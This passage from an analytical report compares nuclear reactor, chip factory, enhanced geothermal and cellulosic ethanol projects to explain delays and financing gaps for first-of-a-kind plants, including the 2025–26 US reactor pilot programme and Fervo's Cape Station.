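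The American AP1000 and the French EPR were slow to build even in China, where reactors usually take five to seven years. Sanmen 1 was the world's first AP1000 to start up, and its new type of coolant pump caused part of the delay. A first-of-a-kind plant can evidently take an experienced builder three or four years longer. The host country mattered much more for the EPR, which took twice as long in France as in China. For both designs, the builders changed along with the country, so these comparisons don't isolate the country's effect.

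Vogtle 3 and Shin-Hanul 1 took almost the same time to build but were delayed at different stages. In *Comparison of APR1400(Shin-Hanul 1,2) and AP1000(Vogtle 3,4) construction*, Kwak and Lee (2024) compared 768 recorded activities at Vogtle with similar records from South Korea. The South Koreans finished most of the structure within three years. The Americans needed about four years to get from the foundations to ground level, and construction went on for almost eight and a half years.

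South Korea then lost its lead. Installing pipes, cables and machinery took more than three years after the structure was up and the reactor vessel was in place. A licensing dispute over a hydrogen-removal device and a government policy to phase out nuclear power caused further delay. The stage between the first pressure test and fuel loading, which includes most of the testing and licensing, was shorter at Vogtle, even during the pandemic. Contrary to the two countries' reputations, construction caused most of the American delay in this comparison, while South Korea's delay was partly institutional.

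Some of Vogtle's delay came from a method meant to save time. Factories made large sections of the plant in advance, and a crane lowered them in through the open top, so work on the outer shield building had to wait for work inside. Kwak and Lee calculated that separating the two jobs would have saved nearly 11 months, and that pouring concrete at the South Korean rate would have saved far more. They did the study with the South Korean nuclear company KHNP, which would benefit from that conclusion. They also assumed, rather than showed, that American crews under American inspection could match the South Korean rate.

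### Chip factories

Chip factories provide a comparison with an industry that has no radiation or reactor regulators and little public fear. They are also large and complicated, and several of the same countries build them. John VerWey's *No Permits, No Fabs* (2021), written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, gives construction times for 635 chip factories. The data cover 1990 to 2020 and measure the time from the start of construction to the start of production.

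| Country | Average, days |
|---|---|
| Japan | 584 |
| South Korea | 620 |
| Taiwan | 654 |
| China | 701 |
| United States | 736 |

Countries rank in much the same order for chip factory build times as for reactors, but the differences are far smaller. An American chip factory took 26% longer to build than a Japanese one, whereas Vogtle 3 took more than two and a half times as long as the average Japanese reactor. If the chip figures reflect how well a country builds complicated things in general, this general ability can explain only a small part of the nuclear gap. The rest would have to come from something specific to reactors, such as regulation, design or the long break in American orders.

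The average time to build a factory in the United States rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s, when Taiwan's average was 642. VerWey blamed overlapping federal, state and local permits for much of the American delay. But newer factories are also bigger and more complex, and the United States was building fewer of them, so its builders may have lost practice here too.

More recent figures show a wider gap. In 2025 Exyte, an engineering company that builds chip factories, put their typical construction time at 19 months in Taiwan and 38 in the United States. The Taiwanese chip maker TSMC began building its first Arizona factory in April 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024, about 44 months later. Its factory in Kumamoto, Japan, took about 32 months. In 2023 TSMC announced a delay in Arizona, which it attributed to a shortage of workers with the skills to install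 its equipment, and it sent experienced technicians from Taiwan to train workers there.

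## The US reactor pilot programme of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025, the United States came close to testing what happens when a country changes its rules for reactors and little else, though only for small test reactors. Comparisons between countries can't show this. President Donald Trump's Executive Order 14301, published in the Federal Register as *Reforming Nuclear Reactor Testing at the Department of Energy* (2025), let private companies run test reactors under the authorization of the Department of Energy, without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

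American law gives the NRC authority over reactors that demonstrate a design's suitability for commercial use. The order classes advanced reactors that produce no commercial electricity as research, which puts them under the Department of Energy. The distinction between research and commercial demonstration is narrow. When the first of these reactors started up, the department announced that the test would inform the licensing of future commercial reactors.

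The order directed the department to approve at least three reactors outside the national laboratories, aiming to bring each to criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, by 4 July 2026. It also directed the department to shorten or eliminate environmental reviews where the law allowed. The department now has a categorical exclusion for advanced reactors, which exempts qualifying projects from individual assessment. According to PRIA's *Categorical Exclusion for Advanced Nuclear Reactors*, the department may still require one for projects that do not meet the conditions.

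In August 2025 the department chose 11 projects from 10 companies for its Reactor Pilot Program. The companies agreed to pay their own costs. A successor, the Nuclear Energy Launch Pad, began in March 2026.

### How authorization works

A developer has to pass five steps, as the website Freedom Bunker (2026) lists them:

1. a partnership agreement with the department
2. a nuclear safety design agreement, on how the design will meet safety requirements
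3. a preliminary safety analysis, covering the hazards and the planned protections
4. a final safety analysis
5. a readiness review, which checks that the equipment, staff and procedures are ready for start-up

The order gives each applicant a team of officials who help it through the process and report directly to the Energy Secretary. Developers can also build while the safety review is under way, according to Asianet Newsable's *OKLO Stock Slips Even As Groves Nuclear Reactor Reaches Criticality*. As in the battery example, overlapping two steps saves time even if neither gets shorter.

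### Seven reactors in 2026

Freedom Bunker lists seven new designs that reached criticality in 2026. Announcements by the department or the developers confirm the five that came from the department's two programmes. This report relies on Freedom Bunker alone for the other two, ZiaCore and eVinci, which ran at a government centre for criticality experiments in Nevada.

| Reactor | Developer | Site | First critical, 2026 | Time taken |
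|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZiaCore | Los Alamos National Laboratory | Nevada | April–May | – |
| Mark-0 | Antares | Idaho National Laboratory | 4 June | Under 10 months from selection |
| Ward 250 | Valar Atomics | Emery County, Utah | 18 June | 9 months from an empty site |
| Unity | Deployable Energy | Idaho National Laboratory | 30 June | About 150 days from project start |
| Aalo-X test reactor | Aalo Atomics | Edge of Idaho National Laboratory | 4 July | Under 8 months from groundbreaking |
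| Groves | Oklo | Lockhart, Texas | 5 August | Under 12 months from groundbreaking |
| eVinci, one-fifth scale | Westinghouse | Nevada | 24 August | – |

Most of the reported times come from the companies, which started counting at different points. Aalo broke ground two weeks after its selection in August 2025, more than ten months before criticality. Its figure of under eight months covers only the test reactor. The company told World Nuclear News that it had gone from founding to fission in less than three years (*Criticality for fourth US microreactor to meet 4 July deadline*, 2026). That period is a better guide to how long a new design takes.

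The department announced that it had beaten the President's goal, with four reactors critical by 4 July. On a strict reading, the programme missed the goal, because the order called for three reactors outside the national laboratories and only Valar's clearly qualified. Antares and Deployable had used the Idaho laboratory, and Aalo had built on land at the laboratory's border.

Progress was also uneven. Of the 11 projects chosen in August 2025, four had reached criticality by late November 2026.

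### What zero-power criticality shows

Each fission releases neutrons, some of which cause further fissions. Let k be the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. A chain reaction dies out if k is below 1 and sustains itself if k is exactly 1, when the reactor is said to be critical.

Operators normally approach this point step by step. They place a neutron source in the core, add fuel or withdraw control rods, and count neutrons after each step. Each source neutron starts a dwindling chain, so the total is multiplied by

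1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

The multiplication is 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99. Operators can plot the inverse of the neutron count to predict how much more fuel will make the reactor critical. If the core goes critical close to the point the designers calculated, their model of the chain reaction is probably sound.

In a zero-power test, the reactor does not reach its full operating temperature and no coolant actively carries heat away, as World Nuclear News explains in *Valar Atomics achieves criticality in DOE Reactor Pilot Program* (2026). The test therefore gives little information about pumps, heat exchangers or hot metal parts. It also causes almost no wear, so it can't show how materials behave after years of irradiation. At 100 watts, a core would need about 137 years to release the heat that a 5-megawatt reactor gives off in a day.

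The Department of Energy overstated the Mark-0 result when it announced that the test "confirms that the reactor can operate safely". The same announcement acknowledged that Antares needed further tests and an NRC licence before selling reactors. Aalo made the narrower claim that criticality had validated its reactor physics, control systems, fuelling procedures and supply chain. Its test core was full-scale, so the results should apply to its planned 10-megawatt reactor better than results from a miniature would.

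Two of the seven went somewhat further. Westinghouse repeated its test at 663°C, which shows how the chain reaction behaves in a hot core. Valar began raising the power of Ward 250 on 23 June and ran an Nvidia chip from the reactor on 1 July, according to the newsletter *The Race to Criticality* (genathekernel, 2026). Such a chip needs roughly a kilowatt, so this demonstrated the whole process from fission to electricity at a tiny fraction of the reactor's intended 5 megawatts.

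### What the projects inherited

The developers built on earlier government work. Mark-0 and Ward 250 use TRISO, a coated-particle fuel that the government had spent nearly two decades qualifying. A new fuel would probably not have delayed the zero-power tests much, because they put little stress on the fuel, but it would have delayed a commercial reactor later.

Many of the basic designs are also old. Antares cools its reactor with sodium heat pipes, sealed tubes in which sodium boils at one end and condenses at the other. Researchers had studied such reactors during the Cold War. Last Energy, another company in the programme, uses pressurized-water technology, as most existing American plants do.

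Government sites and staff saved the companies further work. Mark-0 was the 53rd reactor built at the Idaho site since 1951. Jacobs (2026) reports in *The US now has three microreactors running* that the department gave Antares and Deployable access to its laboratories. Deployable's chief executive credited the Idaho staff with helping the company meet the deadline. Valar built elsewhere, but the US Air Force flew its reactor from California to Utah.

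Oklo is a partial exception. It built Groves on undeveloped private land and made or bought all the components and fuel itself. But Groves is a low-power reactor for research and training, so Oklo avoided the harder engineering of a power plant.

### The dispute over what the programme proved

Aalo's president, Yasir Arafat, said in a statement published by the Department of Energy (2026) that the "hardest problem in nuclear was never the physics" and that the country had forgotten how to build. Michael Goff, a senior official in the department's nuclear office, told Politico that nuclear power need not take long in "the right enabling environment".

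Arafat blames lost production know-how, whereas Goff blames institutions. The fast start-ups fit Goff's explanation better, because a company could hardly have rebuilt a country's construction skills in eight months. But it may have needed far fewer of those skills than the builders of Vogtle did, since small reactors require much less concrete, pipework and coordination.

As Arafat says, engineers have long known how to calculate a chain reaction. But testing time depends on slower processes such as corrosion and radiation damage, so this knowledge does not show how much of the delay is due to testing. His company's test took place before any of those processes had begun to matter.

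Critics reply that running small reactors at zero or low power provides little evidence about commercial plants. *Trump DOE hits its target on small nuclear reactors* (Acharya and Tamborrino, 2026) reports experts' view that it could be years before enough small reactors exist to supply much electricity. The newsletter *The Race to Criticality*, although enthusiastic about the programme, calls criticality the relatively easy part. It argues that almost every advanced reactor concept in American history got stuck at the next stage, when the developer had to reach full power, run reliably, get a commercial licence and find a customer.

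Breakthrough Journal, published by the pro-nuclear Breakthrough Institute, takes a middle position, describing the programme as a test of whether American developers could again build something, learn from it and improve it before scaling up. It says the programme moves designs from technology readiness level 3 to level 5 or 6. Earlier projects often tried to skip levels 5 to 7 by going straight to a full-scale plant. A prototype can reveal, for example, that a part which looks perfect on a computer always comes out of the machine with a rough edge that someone has to remove by hand.

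This is the most convincing of the three views, though level 5 or 6 seems high for a cold core. Those levels on NASA's scale require tests in a relevant environment, which for a power reactor presumably includes heat and radiation. Breakthrough Journal also concedes that the deadline was partly for publicity and that the programme arguably diverted some companies from commercial products. A company that builds a core only to meet a date may learn less than one that waits until it can test the whole reactor.

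### Safety review and independence

The order makes the Energy Secretary responsible both for judging the reactors and for getting them running by a deadline. It also requires each applicant's team to assist the applicant, and the team includes officials who can approve or oppose the application. Congress had separated promotion from regulation in 1974, when it broke up the Atomic Energy Commission and created the NRC.

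The concern grows if the NRC later relies on the department's judgement. Executive Order 14300, signed on the same day, directed the NRC to create a faster route for designs that the energy or defence department had tested, and to review only the risks of the new use, not those already addressed (NRC proposal, Federal Register, 2026). When the two agencies signed an agreement on this in October 2025, some scientists and former regulators warned that it could endanger public health (Camacho (2025), *Nuclear regulator signs on to streamlined reactor licensing*). Guidance from December 2025 lets NRC staff observe the two departments' safety reviews, ask questions and submit comments, which is weaker than being able to refuse approval (Camacho (2026), *Nuclear regulators spell out role in DOE, Pentagon reactor reviews*).

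On 22 October 2026 the NRC finalized a rule that lets applicants for commercial licences use analyses and test data from these demonstrations. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* lists the Heritage Foundation, Valar and Deep Fission among the rule's supporters, and the Union of Concerned Scientists and two state energy agencies among its sceptics. Opponents objected that some of the data might be classified and that the Departments of Energy and Defense accept different levels of risk and containment from those required of civilian plants.

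The NRC replied that it would still review every application independently, and added a clause confirming that safety standards had not changed. Applicants must also identify any difference in design, site or hazards between the demonstration and the commercial plant, according to ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*. In principle, this answers much of the objection. The NRC already treats the government's data on coated-particle fuel in much the same way.

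The review's independence will depend in practice on the people who carry it out, and overstretched reviewers have a strong reason to accept an analysis that another department has already approved. The NRC has been losing staff unusually fast, and the White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more positions. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that those leaving were "the very senior, most experienced folks". In November the agency also narrowed the role of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts (The Vanguard USA, *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI*, 2026).

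### The full-power runs

Radiant missed the July date because it was preparing a more demanding test. Its 1-megawatt Kaleidos reactor is meant to run at the Idaho laboratory for the equivalent of 60 days at full power. In late October the department approved the reactor's final safety analysis, the first in the industry to cover full-power operation. On 19 November Radiant said the readiness review was under way.

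Sixty days is enough to reveal many faults in cooling and control. But the first coated-particle fuel test took 620 full-power days, about ten times as long, so slow damage to the reactor's other parts could easily go unnoticed. Antares has dismantled Mark-0 and plans to run its successor, Mark-1, for six months at full electrical output in 2027. Aalo plans to power a data centre on its site with a second, 10-megawatt reactor in the same year.

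Three more reactors were close to criticality in November: Kaleidos; Last Energy's pilot in Texas, which needed only its readiness review; and MARVEL, the Idaho laboratory's own microreactor, which the laboratory expected to start in December. Groves had moved from start-up to routine use. The department cleared it for unrestricted operation, and Oklo is using it for training and equipment tests (Oklo, 2026).

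### Which delay the order removed

The order removed much of the wait for permission to start a small test reactor, but nobody can say how many months that saved. The NRC's review of a NuScale design, which took almost 42 months, is a poor baseline for a test reactor because the application was for commercial power plants. The developers also had a presidential deadline, help from officials and, in several cases, a government laboratory. Any of these might have sped them up under the old rules too.

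Seven of the original 11 projects were still not critical after 15 months on the faster route, so approval was evidently not the only obstacle. Some were attempting much more. Oklo's Aurora, for example, is designed to produce 75 megawatts. Approval still seems to have delayed others. Groves was waiting for it in early July and went critical a month later.

The order postponed the NRC's review of commercial reactors but did not abolish it. The NRC's chairman has set targets of about 18 months for reviewing a first design and 12 for a repeat. If a company finished a six-month run in December 2027 and only then applied, an 18-month review would last until mid-2029, and any construction that requires the licence could start only after that. Applying during the run would save months, but the NRC would have to begin its review before it had all the data.

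Orders may come sooner from the armed forces. In August the US Army awarded five companies up to $2.2 billion to build and operate microreactors at its bases. The awards could give the companies their first chance to build the same model repeatedly. Radiant is building a factory in Tennessee meant to produce 50 reactors a year, but until it or a competitor has built a series of reactors, there is no experience curve from which to judge whether small reactors will become cheap.

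## Enhanced geothermal power and the financing of first plants

The companies in the reactor pilot programme paid for their own test cores. A commercial plant costs far more, and many energy technologies stall because nobody will pay for the first plant. Enhanced geothermal power got past this obstacle in 2026. Its leading developer took most of its methods from the oil industry, so the case gives some idea of what financing adds when much of the know-how already exists.

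### The valley of death

A venture fund buys shares in young companies, expects most of them to fail and relies on a few that repay many times its investment. A first-of-a-kind plant, which may cost from $50 million to several hundred million, is a poor fit for such a fund. In the Council on Foreign Relations' essay collection *Financing the Missing Middle* (2026), Brentan Alexander of the company Roebling estimates that the plant costs more than ten times a typical venture investment and returns 10% to 20% at best, too little to make up for a fund's failures.

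Banks and infrastructure funds have enough money but can't afford many failures. A lender who earns 8% a year needs a year's interest from 12 or 13 sound loans to make up for one that is never repaid. Such lenders want to see a similar plant already running, so someone else has to pay for the first one.

Developers often hope to fund a first plant through project finance, in which lenders and investors fund a separate company that owns only the plant and are repaid from its revenue. Alexander objects that project finance is a way of arranging contracts, not a pool of money. Each contract passes a risk to someone willing to bear it. For example, a builder might commit to a price and a completion date, and a customer might sign an offtake contract, agreeing to buy the plant's output for years on fixed terms.

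The arrangement breaks down when nobody can price a risk. Even ordinary power projects run 50% over budget and 60% over schedule on average, according to McKinsey figures that Alexander cites. With no earlier plant for comparison, investors can't tell how much worse the overruns on a new technology might be, and many decline to invest.

### When refusing to invest is a mistake

Investors may be right to refuse. Suppose a first plant costs C = $100 million and works with probability p = 0.5. If it works, it is worth V = $150 million to its owner and teaches other firms lessons worth K = $80 million. If it fails, it is worth nothing and teaches nothing. In millions of dollars, the expected gains are

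Owner: pV − C = 75 − 100 = −25

Society: p(V + K) − C = 115 − 100 = +15

The owner refuses, although society would gain $15 million from the plant. The market fails here because the owner can't charge competitors for what they learn. If p is 0.3, however, society can expect to lose $31 million, so refusing is the right decision for society as well as the owner.

With these figures, refusal is a mistake only if p is between 43% (100/230) and 67% (100/150). Above 67% the owner builds without help, and below 43% nobody should build. Disagreements about subsidies for first plants are therefore often disagreements about technical risk. Cost matters too, since a 50% overrun would turn society's gain of $15 million into a loss of $35 million.

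The example leaves out some benefits. Developers can also learn from a failed plant, although at p = 0.3 those lessons would have to be worth $44 million to justify building it. Jacquelyn Pless, an economist at MIT, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations essays that markets don't fully reward clean plants for reducing pollution. She also describes a coordination problem, in which suppliers wait for customers, customers wait for suppliers and lenders wait for both.

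Estimates of the total funding shortage don't show how much of it is a market failure. The energy investors Francis O'Sullivan and Gokul Raghavan put the shortage at $100 billion to $200 billion. They counted about $270 billion raised in the United States and Europe between 2017 and 2022 for the move to low-carbon energy. About $120 billion was early and mid-stage venture capital and $100 billion was for proven technology, which left only $55 billion for the stage in between. Their estimate measures the investment needed, so it counts a plant with a 30% chance of working the same as one with a 50% chance. As energy investors, they also stand to gain if governments or other investors share the risk.

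### Howell's comparison of grant applicants

Better evidence on whether good companies lack money comes from comparing firms that narrowly won a grant with firms that narrowly missed one. In *Financing Innovation* (2017), the economist Sabrina Howell studied the Department of Energy's grants to small businesses. Officials ranked the applicants in each competition, and the budget determined how many received grants. Firms just above and below the cut-off were probably much alike, so later differences between them are mostly due to the grant.

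Howell found that a first-stage grant of about $150,000 increased a firm's chance of later raising venture capital from 10% to 19%. Winners also patented more and were more likely to earn revenue. Howell concluded that the grants helped by paying for prototypes, which reduced investors' doubts about the technology, and that the prestige of winning mattered little. Second-stage grants of about $1 million had much weaker effects.

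These results show that some promising firms were short of money at the prototype stage, but they are weak evidence about first plants, which can cost a thousand times as much as the grants that worked best.

### Fervo's pilot in Nevada

Conventional geothermal plants draw hot water from natural cracks in the rock, so they are confined to places such as Iceland and parts of California, and a well that misses the cracks is useless. Fervo Energy, a Houston company launched in 2017, makes its own cracks by drilling parallel horizontal wells through hot rock and fracturing the rock between them. Water goes down one well, heats up in the fractures and comes back up another. At the surface it heats a second fluid, which drives a turbine.

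Most of these methods came from shale drilling. In a technical presentation for Fervo, McConville (2023) lists horizontal wells, fracturing in many stages, grains that hold the cracks open and fibre-optic cables that monitor the flow.

Fervo Energy's pilot, Project Red, began operating in Nevada in 2023. According to the company's announcement that July, it had one pair of wells, with horizontal sections about a kilometre long in rock at up to 191°C. Fervo calculated from an early test that the pair could support 3.5 megawatts. Average net output over 614 days of operation was 1.4 megawatts, according to the trade magazine GEO ExPro. The magazine's writers objected when Fervo presented these results as proof "at scale". But Fervo had made the wells short and close together to learn quickly, accepting lower output.

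### Paying for Cape Station

Fervo started building its first large plant, Cape Station in Utah, before it had long-term results from its pilot. It broke ground in June 2023, a month before it announced the pilot's test results. Fervo Energy (2024) reported that it had drilled 15 wells at Cape Station in a year, and that hot water from the first well tested could generate over 10 megawatts, about three times as much as a production well at the pilot.

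The table shows the main financing with public terms. It draws on Fervo Energy's draft *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2025) and the company's first-quarter 2026 results.

| Date | Source of money | Amount | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | X-Caliber Rural Capital | $100 million | Construction loan |
| November 2024 | Mercuria, a commodity trader | $100 million, plus $80 million in letters of credit | Company loan, plus promises to pay Fervo's business partners if it can't |
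| Early 2026 | Project lenders | $421.4 million | Non-recourse loan for the first 100 megawatts |
| May 2026 | Stock market | $2.2 billion | 80.5 million new shares at $27 |

Fervo had raised nearly $2 billion before the share sale, Canary Media reported. About $1.2 billion of that went to the company as a whole, according to Quartr's *Fervo Energy (FRVO) Registration filing summary*.

The order in which Fervo raised its money fits the theory of the valley of death. Lenders who make a non-recourse loan can claim only the project's assets if it fails, so they need to be confident that the plant will work. Fervo's $421.4 million non-recourse loan came more than two and a half years after construction began. By then the company had tested its wells and sold all the planned output, and first power was months away. Investors willing to take more risk had paid for most of the earlier work.

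California helped create the demand. In 2021 its regulator ordered electricity retailers to buy a combined 1,000 megawatts of zero-emission power that depended on neither the weather nor batteries. By April 2025 Fervo Energy had sold all 500 megawatts planned for Cape Station, the last 31 to Shell under a 15-year contract. Fervo announced this together with a redesign of the wells that had raised the plant's planned capacity by 100 megawatts without extra drilling. Morning Energy's *Granite Boom* (2026) calculates that the company's contracts pay about $93 per megawatt-hour.

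Fervo had an easier task than most developers of first plants. Alexander points out that electricity has a deep market and a familiar type of long-term contract, which a new kind of cement or fuel may lack. Fervo also had Google as both an investor and a customer. An investor has reasons to sign early that other buyers don't, so Google's contracts are weaker evidence of ordinary demand.

The first of Cape Station's three initial units connected to the grid on 24 September 2026. It entered commercial operation on 30 September, one day before its contract date, according to Fervo Energy (2026). The company said it had built the unit in 23 months, but that covers only the power plant, and the unit took 39 months from groundbreaking. It reached its full 33 megawatts, and the other two units should follow by January 2027, with another 400 megawatts in 2028. The oil industry journal JPT reported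 an earlier plan for 70 megawatts by 2026 and 400 by 2028, so the project is close to its original schedule.

Permits don't appear to have been the main obstacle, since by late 2025 Fervo already had one for a further 1,500 megawatts at the site. Power lines may be a bigger problem. The company told investors in its share sale that it had about 290 megawatts of connection and transmission rights, which it considered enough for its original contracts in California. MarketBeat's *Fervo Energy (NASDAQ:FRVO) Stock Jumps 17.7%* reports that it has since added 105 megawatts. The total of about 395 megawatts would still be less than the 500 megawatts under construction.

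### What came from shale and what from money

Fervo says it cut drilling time by about 75% and drilling cost per foot by about 70% between 2022 and 2024. It also reports that in 2026 it drilled a well nearly 19,500 feet (5.9 km) long in 21 days, in rock at 238°C (Fervo Energy, 2026).

If the 70% fall ran from the first well to about the seventeenth (two in Nevada and 15 in Utah), the learning rate was roughly 25%. That is a little higher than the rate Wright found for aircraft, but some of the fall may have had causes other than learning. Longer wells cost less per foot because setting up the rig costs about the same whatever the well's length. Better drill bits from the oil industry would also lower the cost, however many wells Fervo had drilled. The figures are Fervo's own, and shareholders suing the company allege that drilling costs were not falling as it had claimed.

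Fervo's crews were also experienced, because the company hires oilfield contractors. It says it does not need to build a supply chain or retrain hundreds of workers. Much of the production know-how therefore existed before Fervo drilled anything, and the company mainly had to learn how to apply it to hotter, harder rock.

Know-how alone had not been enough. Shale drilling had already transformed American oil and gas production by the early 2010s, yet Fervo's pilot started only in 2023. Over the intervening decade, California's order and then data centres increased demand for round-the-clock clean power, and investors became willing to finance a large plant. Some of the delay was probably due to engineering rather than a lack of money or customers. But even with $2 billion, Fervo would probably have started much more slowly if the oil industry had not spent years learning to drill and fracture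 horizontal wells.

Followers benefit here too, as in the worked example. Morning Energy expects Fervo's advantage to fade because the contractors who drill its wells can take what they learn to competitors.

### How long the rock stays hot

Money can't shorten the wait for evidence about how long a reservoir will last. Cold water gradually cools the rock it flows through, and if the rock cools too soon, the plant loses output. Like burn-up in reactor fuel, this cooling has to be observed over time, and drilling more wells doesn't show how one well will perform after 20 years.

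The pilot worked partly as an accelerated test, because water moving between closely spaced wells has less rock to draw heat from. Engineers still need a model to predict from the pilot's results how a larger reservoir will behave, and they have only a few years of data. *It's Getting Hot In Here*, a commentary by the investment firm Stonepeak, called 20 months of stable temperatures encouraging but said the next five to seven years of data would matter most.

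Later temperature readings were less stable. The energy analyst Michael Barnard, who had doubted that enhanced geothermal could grow quickly, examined the pilot's records in Nevada's state database. In *Fervo Has Reached Commercial Scale. What Has It Established?*, Barnard (2026) reports that the water came up at 173°C in November 2025 and 167°C the following May, then dropped to 117°C in June and recovered to 158°C in July. These figures are hard to interpret because Fervo was changing how it ran the wells. The records also show no production for five months from December 2024. According to ThinkGeoEnergy, Fervo attributes its long outages to surface equipment and the grid, and reports 98.4% uptime excluding those outages.

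Barnard acknowledges that Fervo reached commercial scale sooner than he had expected, but he considers the lifetime cost of its power unproven. Fervo can drill more wells if a reservoir cools early, so expensive new wells are a greater risk for lenders than the plant ceasing to work.

Investors' confidence can change much faster than evidence about the rock. Morning Energy reported that Fervo's shares opened in May at 33% above their $27 offer price. In October a critical research report alleged early cooling, water loss and other problems, and the shares later fell as low as $7.79. The low price and the allegations come from Levi's *Fervo Energy Faces Securities Lawsuit After 71% Stock Collapse*, a lawyer's notice seeking investors to join the suit, and no court has ruled on the allegations. At the lowest price, the same number of new shares would have raised about $630 million instead of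 $2.2 billion. Whether a first plant gets built may therefore depend partly on when its developer needs money.

### Guarantees, purchase commitments and insurance

At p = 0.5, a government can make the plant in the worked example worth building by giving the owner support worth an expected $25 million. This could be a grant, a guarantee against part of the loss or a commitment to pay more for the output. All three cost taxpayers the same on average, but they have different effects on a developer who privately believes that p is only 0.3.

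| Remedy | When the government pays | Payment | Owner's expected loss if p is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | At the start | $25 million | $30 million |
| Guarantee | If the plant fails | $50 million | $20 million |
| Purchase commitment | If the plant works | $50 million | $40 million |

The purchase commitment discourages bad projects most, because developers receive nothing from it if they fail. Alex Kizer of the EFI Foundation, an energy think tank, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations essays that the United States relies too much on subsidies to producers and should do more to help buyers sign contracts. One method is a contract for difference, in which a third party pays the producer the shortfall when the market price is below an agreed level and collects the surplus when it is above.

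Purchase commitments bring in no money during construction unless lenders accept them as security, and Pless notes that they don't reduce the risk that the technology fails. Several of the first cellulosic ethanol plants failed even though the fuel had a guaranteed market.

Loan guarantees address lenders' fears more directly. The Department of Energy's Loan Programs Office promises to repay lenders if a project can't. A foundation or government can also provide first-loss capital, which absorbs losses before other investors lose anything. If a foundation puts $20 million of first-loss capital into a plant that later sells for $15 million less than it cost, the other investors still get all their money back.

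A completion guarantee, unlike either remedy, ensures that a half-built plant gets finished, because someone promises to cover overruns until the plant runs. Alexander describes an insurance version, in which the insurer pays if technical problems use up the project's cash, then recovers its money from the plant's revenue before the owners receive any. A few projects have used it, but insurers find such policies hard to offer widely because each project is different and one type of event can lead to claims on several policies at once. Alexander therefore wants the Loan Programs Office to provide the money for completion.

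Public finance can have its own delays. Congress gave the Department of Energy more than $20 billion for a new office to fund demonstration projects. By early 2025 the department had committed 47% of its newly appropriated funding and paid out about 5%, according to EFI Foundation figures that David Hart cites in his introduction to the essays. The Trump administration then closed the office and cancelled many grants and loans, though it kept some support for geothermal power. A developer who had planned a first plant around a cancelled grant would have to look for money again.

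## Cellulosic ethanol, which had money and a guaranteed market

Fervo could use an existing industry's methods when it sought funding. From 2007, American law promised makers of cellulosic ethanol customers, and public programmes helped pay for their plants, but their industry was still new.

Ordinary American ethanol comes from maize kernels, whose starch breaks down easily into sugar that yeast can ferment. Cellulosic ethanol comes from straw, stalks and wood. Most of their sugar is in tough cellulose fibres, bound together by lignin, the substance that stiffens wood. A typical plant shreds the material and opens up the fibres with heat, steam or acid, a step called pretreatment. Enzymes then cut the cellulose into sugars, and the rest is ordinary fermentation and distilling. The raw material is cheap, but the plant has to move, soak and heat large amounts of bulky, gritty solids before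 it has any sugar to ferment.

### The 2007 mandate

The Energy Independence and Security Act of 2007 required the use of 9 billion gallons of renewable fuel in 2008, rising to 36 billion in 2022, with a separate minimum for cellulosic fuel (Congressional Research Service, *The Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS)*, 2020). The cellulosic part was meant to reach 16 billion gallons by 2022, according to the US Energy Information Administration (EIA). Producing that much would take 320 plants, each making 50 million gallons a year.

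Governments also supported individual biorefineries, which turn plant material into fuels or chemicals. Balan, Chiaramonti and Kumar (2013) counted 12 pilot plants, 9 demonstration plants and 6 commercial-scale plants in one group of publicly supported projects.

However, when the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) expects production to fall below the volume set by law, it lowers the mandate to the amount it expects. It must then offer waiver credits, which refiners can buy instead of the fuel. The Congressional Research Service (2015) reports that the EPA found too little production capacity in every year from 2010 to 2016. The table also lists the EPA's published credit prices.

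| Year | Volume in the 2007 law, million gallons | Lowered requirement, million gallons | Waiver credit, per gallon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 100 | 6.5 | $1.56 |
| 2011 | 250 | 6.0 | $1.13 |
| 2012 | 500 | 10.45 | $0.78 |
| 2019 | 8,500 | 418 | $1.77 |

The lowered requirements are forecasts of supply, so actual output may have been even lower. They also include cellulosic fuels other than ethanol. Late in 2023 the refiners' trade group AFPM (2023) asked for relief from a shortfall it valued at $243 million, or about 81 million gallons at its price of about $3 a credit. Refiners gain from a lower requirement, but the EPA was still pricing waiver credits for 2025, which suggests that supply remained short 18 years after the law.

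A plant that worked could still sell its fuel, because the EPA set the requirement to match expected supply. But selling the fuel did not guarantee a profit, because the credits limited its price. Refiners had little reason to pay a premium for cellulosic fuel much above the cost of a credit, which was only 42 cents a gallon in 2013.

### RAND's study of pioneer plants

Research from the early 1980s gave good reason to expect trouble with plants of this kind. The Department of Energy wanted to know why plants for making liquid fuel from coal and shale kept costing more than planned. Merrow, Phillips and Myers (1981) investigated this for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants*. Too few synthetic-fuel plants existed for a statistical study, so they collected confidential records from 34 oil, chemical,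 minerals and engineering firms on 44 broadly similar plants, most of which used some new technology. Private companies had built all the plants, in the United States or Canada.

The researchers compared 106 cost estimates for 40 of the plants with the final costs. The earliest estimates averaged 49% of the final cost and the latest averaged 93%. Outside events such as inflation, new regulations, strikes and bad weather accounted for only about a quarter of the average shortfall, though companies often blamed them.

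Merrow and his colleagues removed the effects of those events and used regression, which estimates the effect of each factor with the others held constant. Cost estimates were too low mainly when much of the plant's cost was in commercially unproven steps, and when the company had done little engineering or site study. The estimates were also worse when impurities built up in the process and when the process had many steps. Together with a measure of how much detail each estimate included, these factors explained 83% of the variation in accuracy.

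Suppose a plant will eventually cost $200 million, half of it in unproven steps, and is otherwise average. While the process is still in development and assumptions about the site are largely guesses, the regression predicts an estimate of about $104 million. Once the engineering and site work are complete, it predicts an estimate of about $164 million. This preparation removes most of the error, but the unproven steps still lead to an overrun.

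A second regression covered the output of 43 plants in months 7 to 12 after start-up, as a percentage of the capacity they were designed for:

Output = 86 − 9.7N + 0.33B − 4.1W − 17.9S

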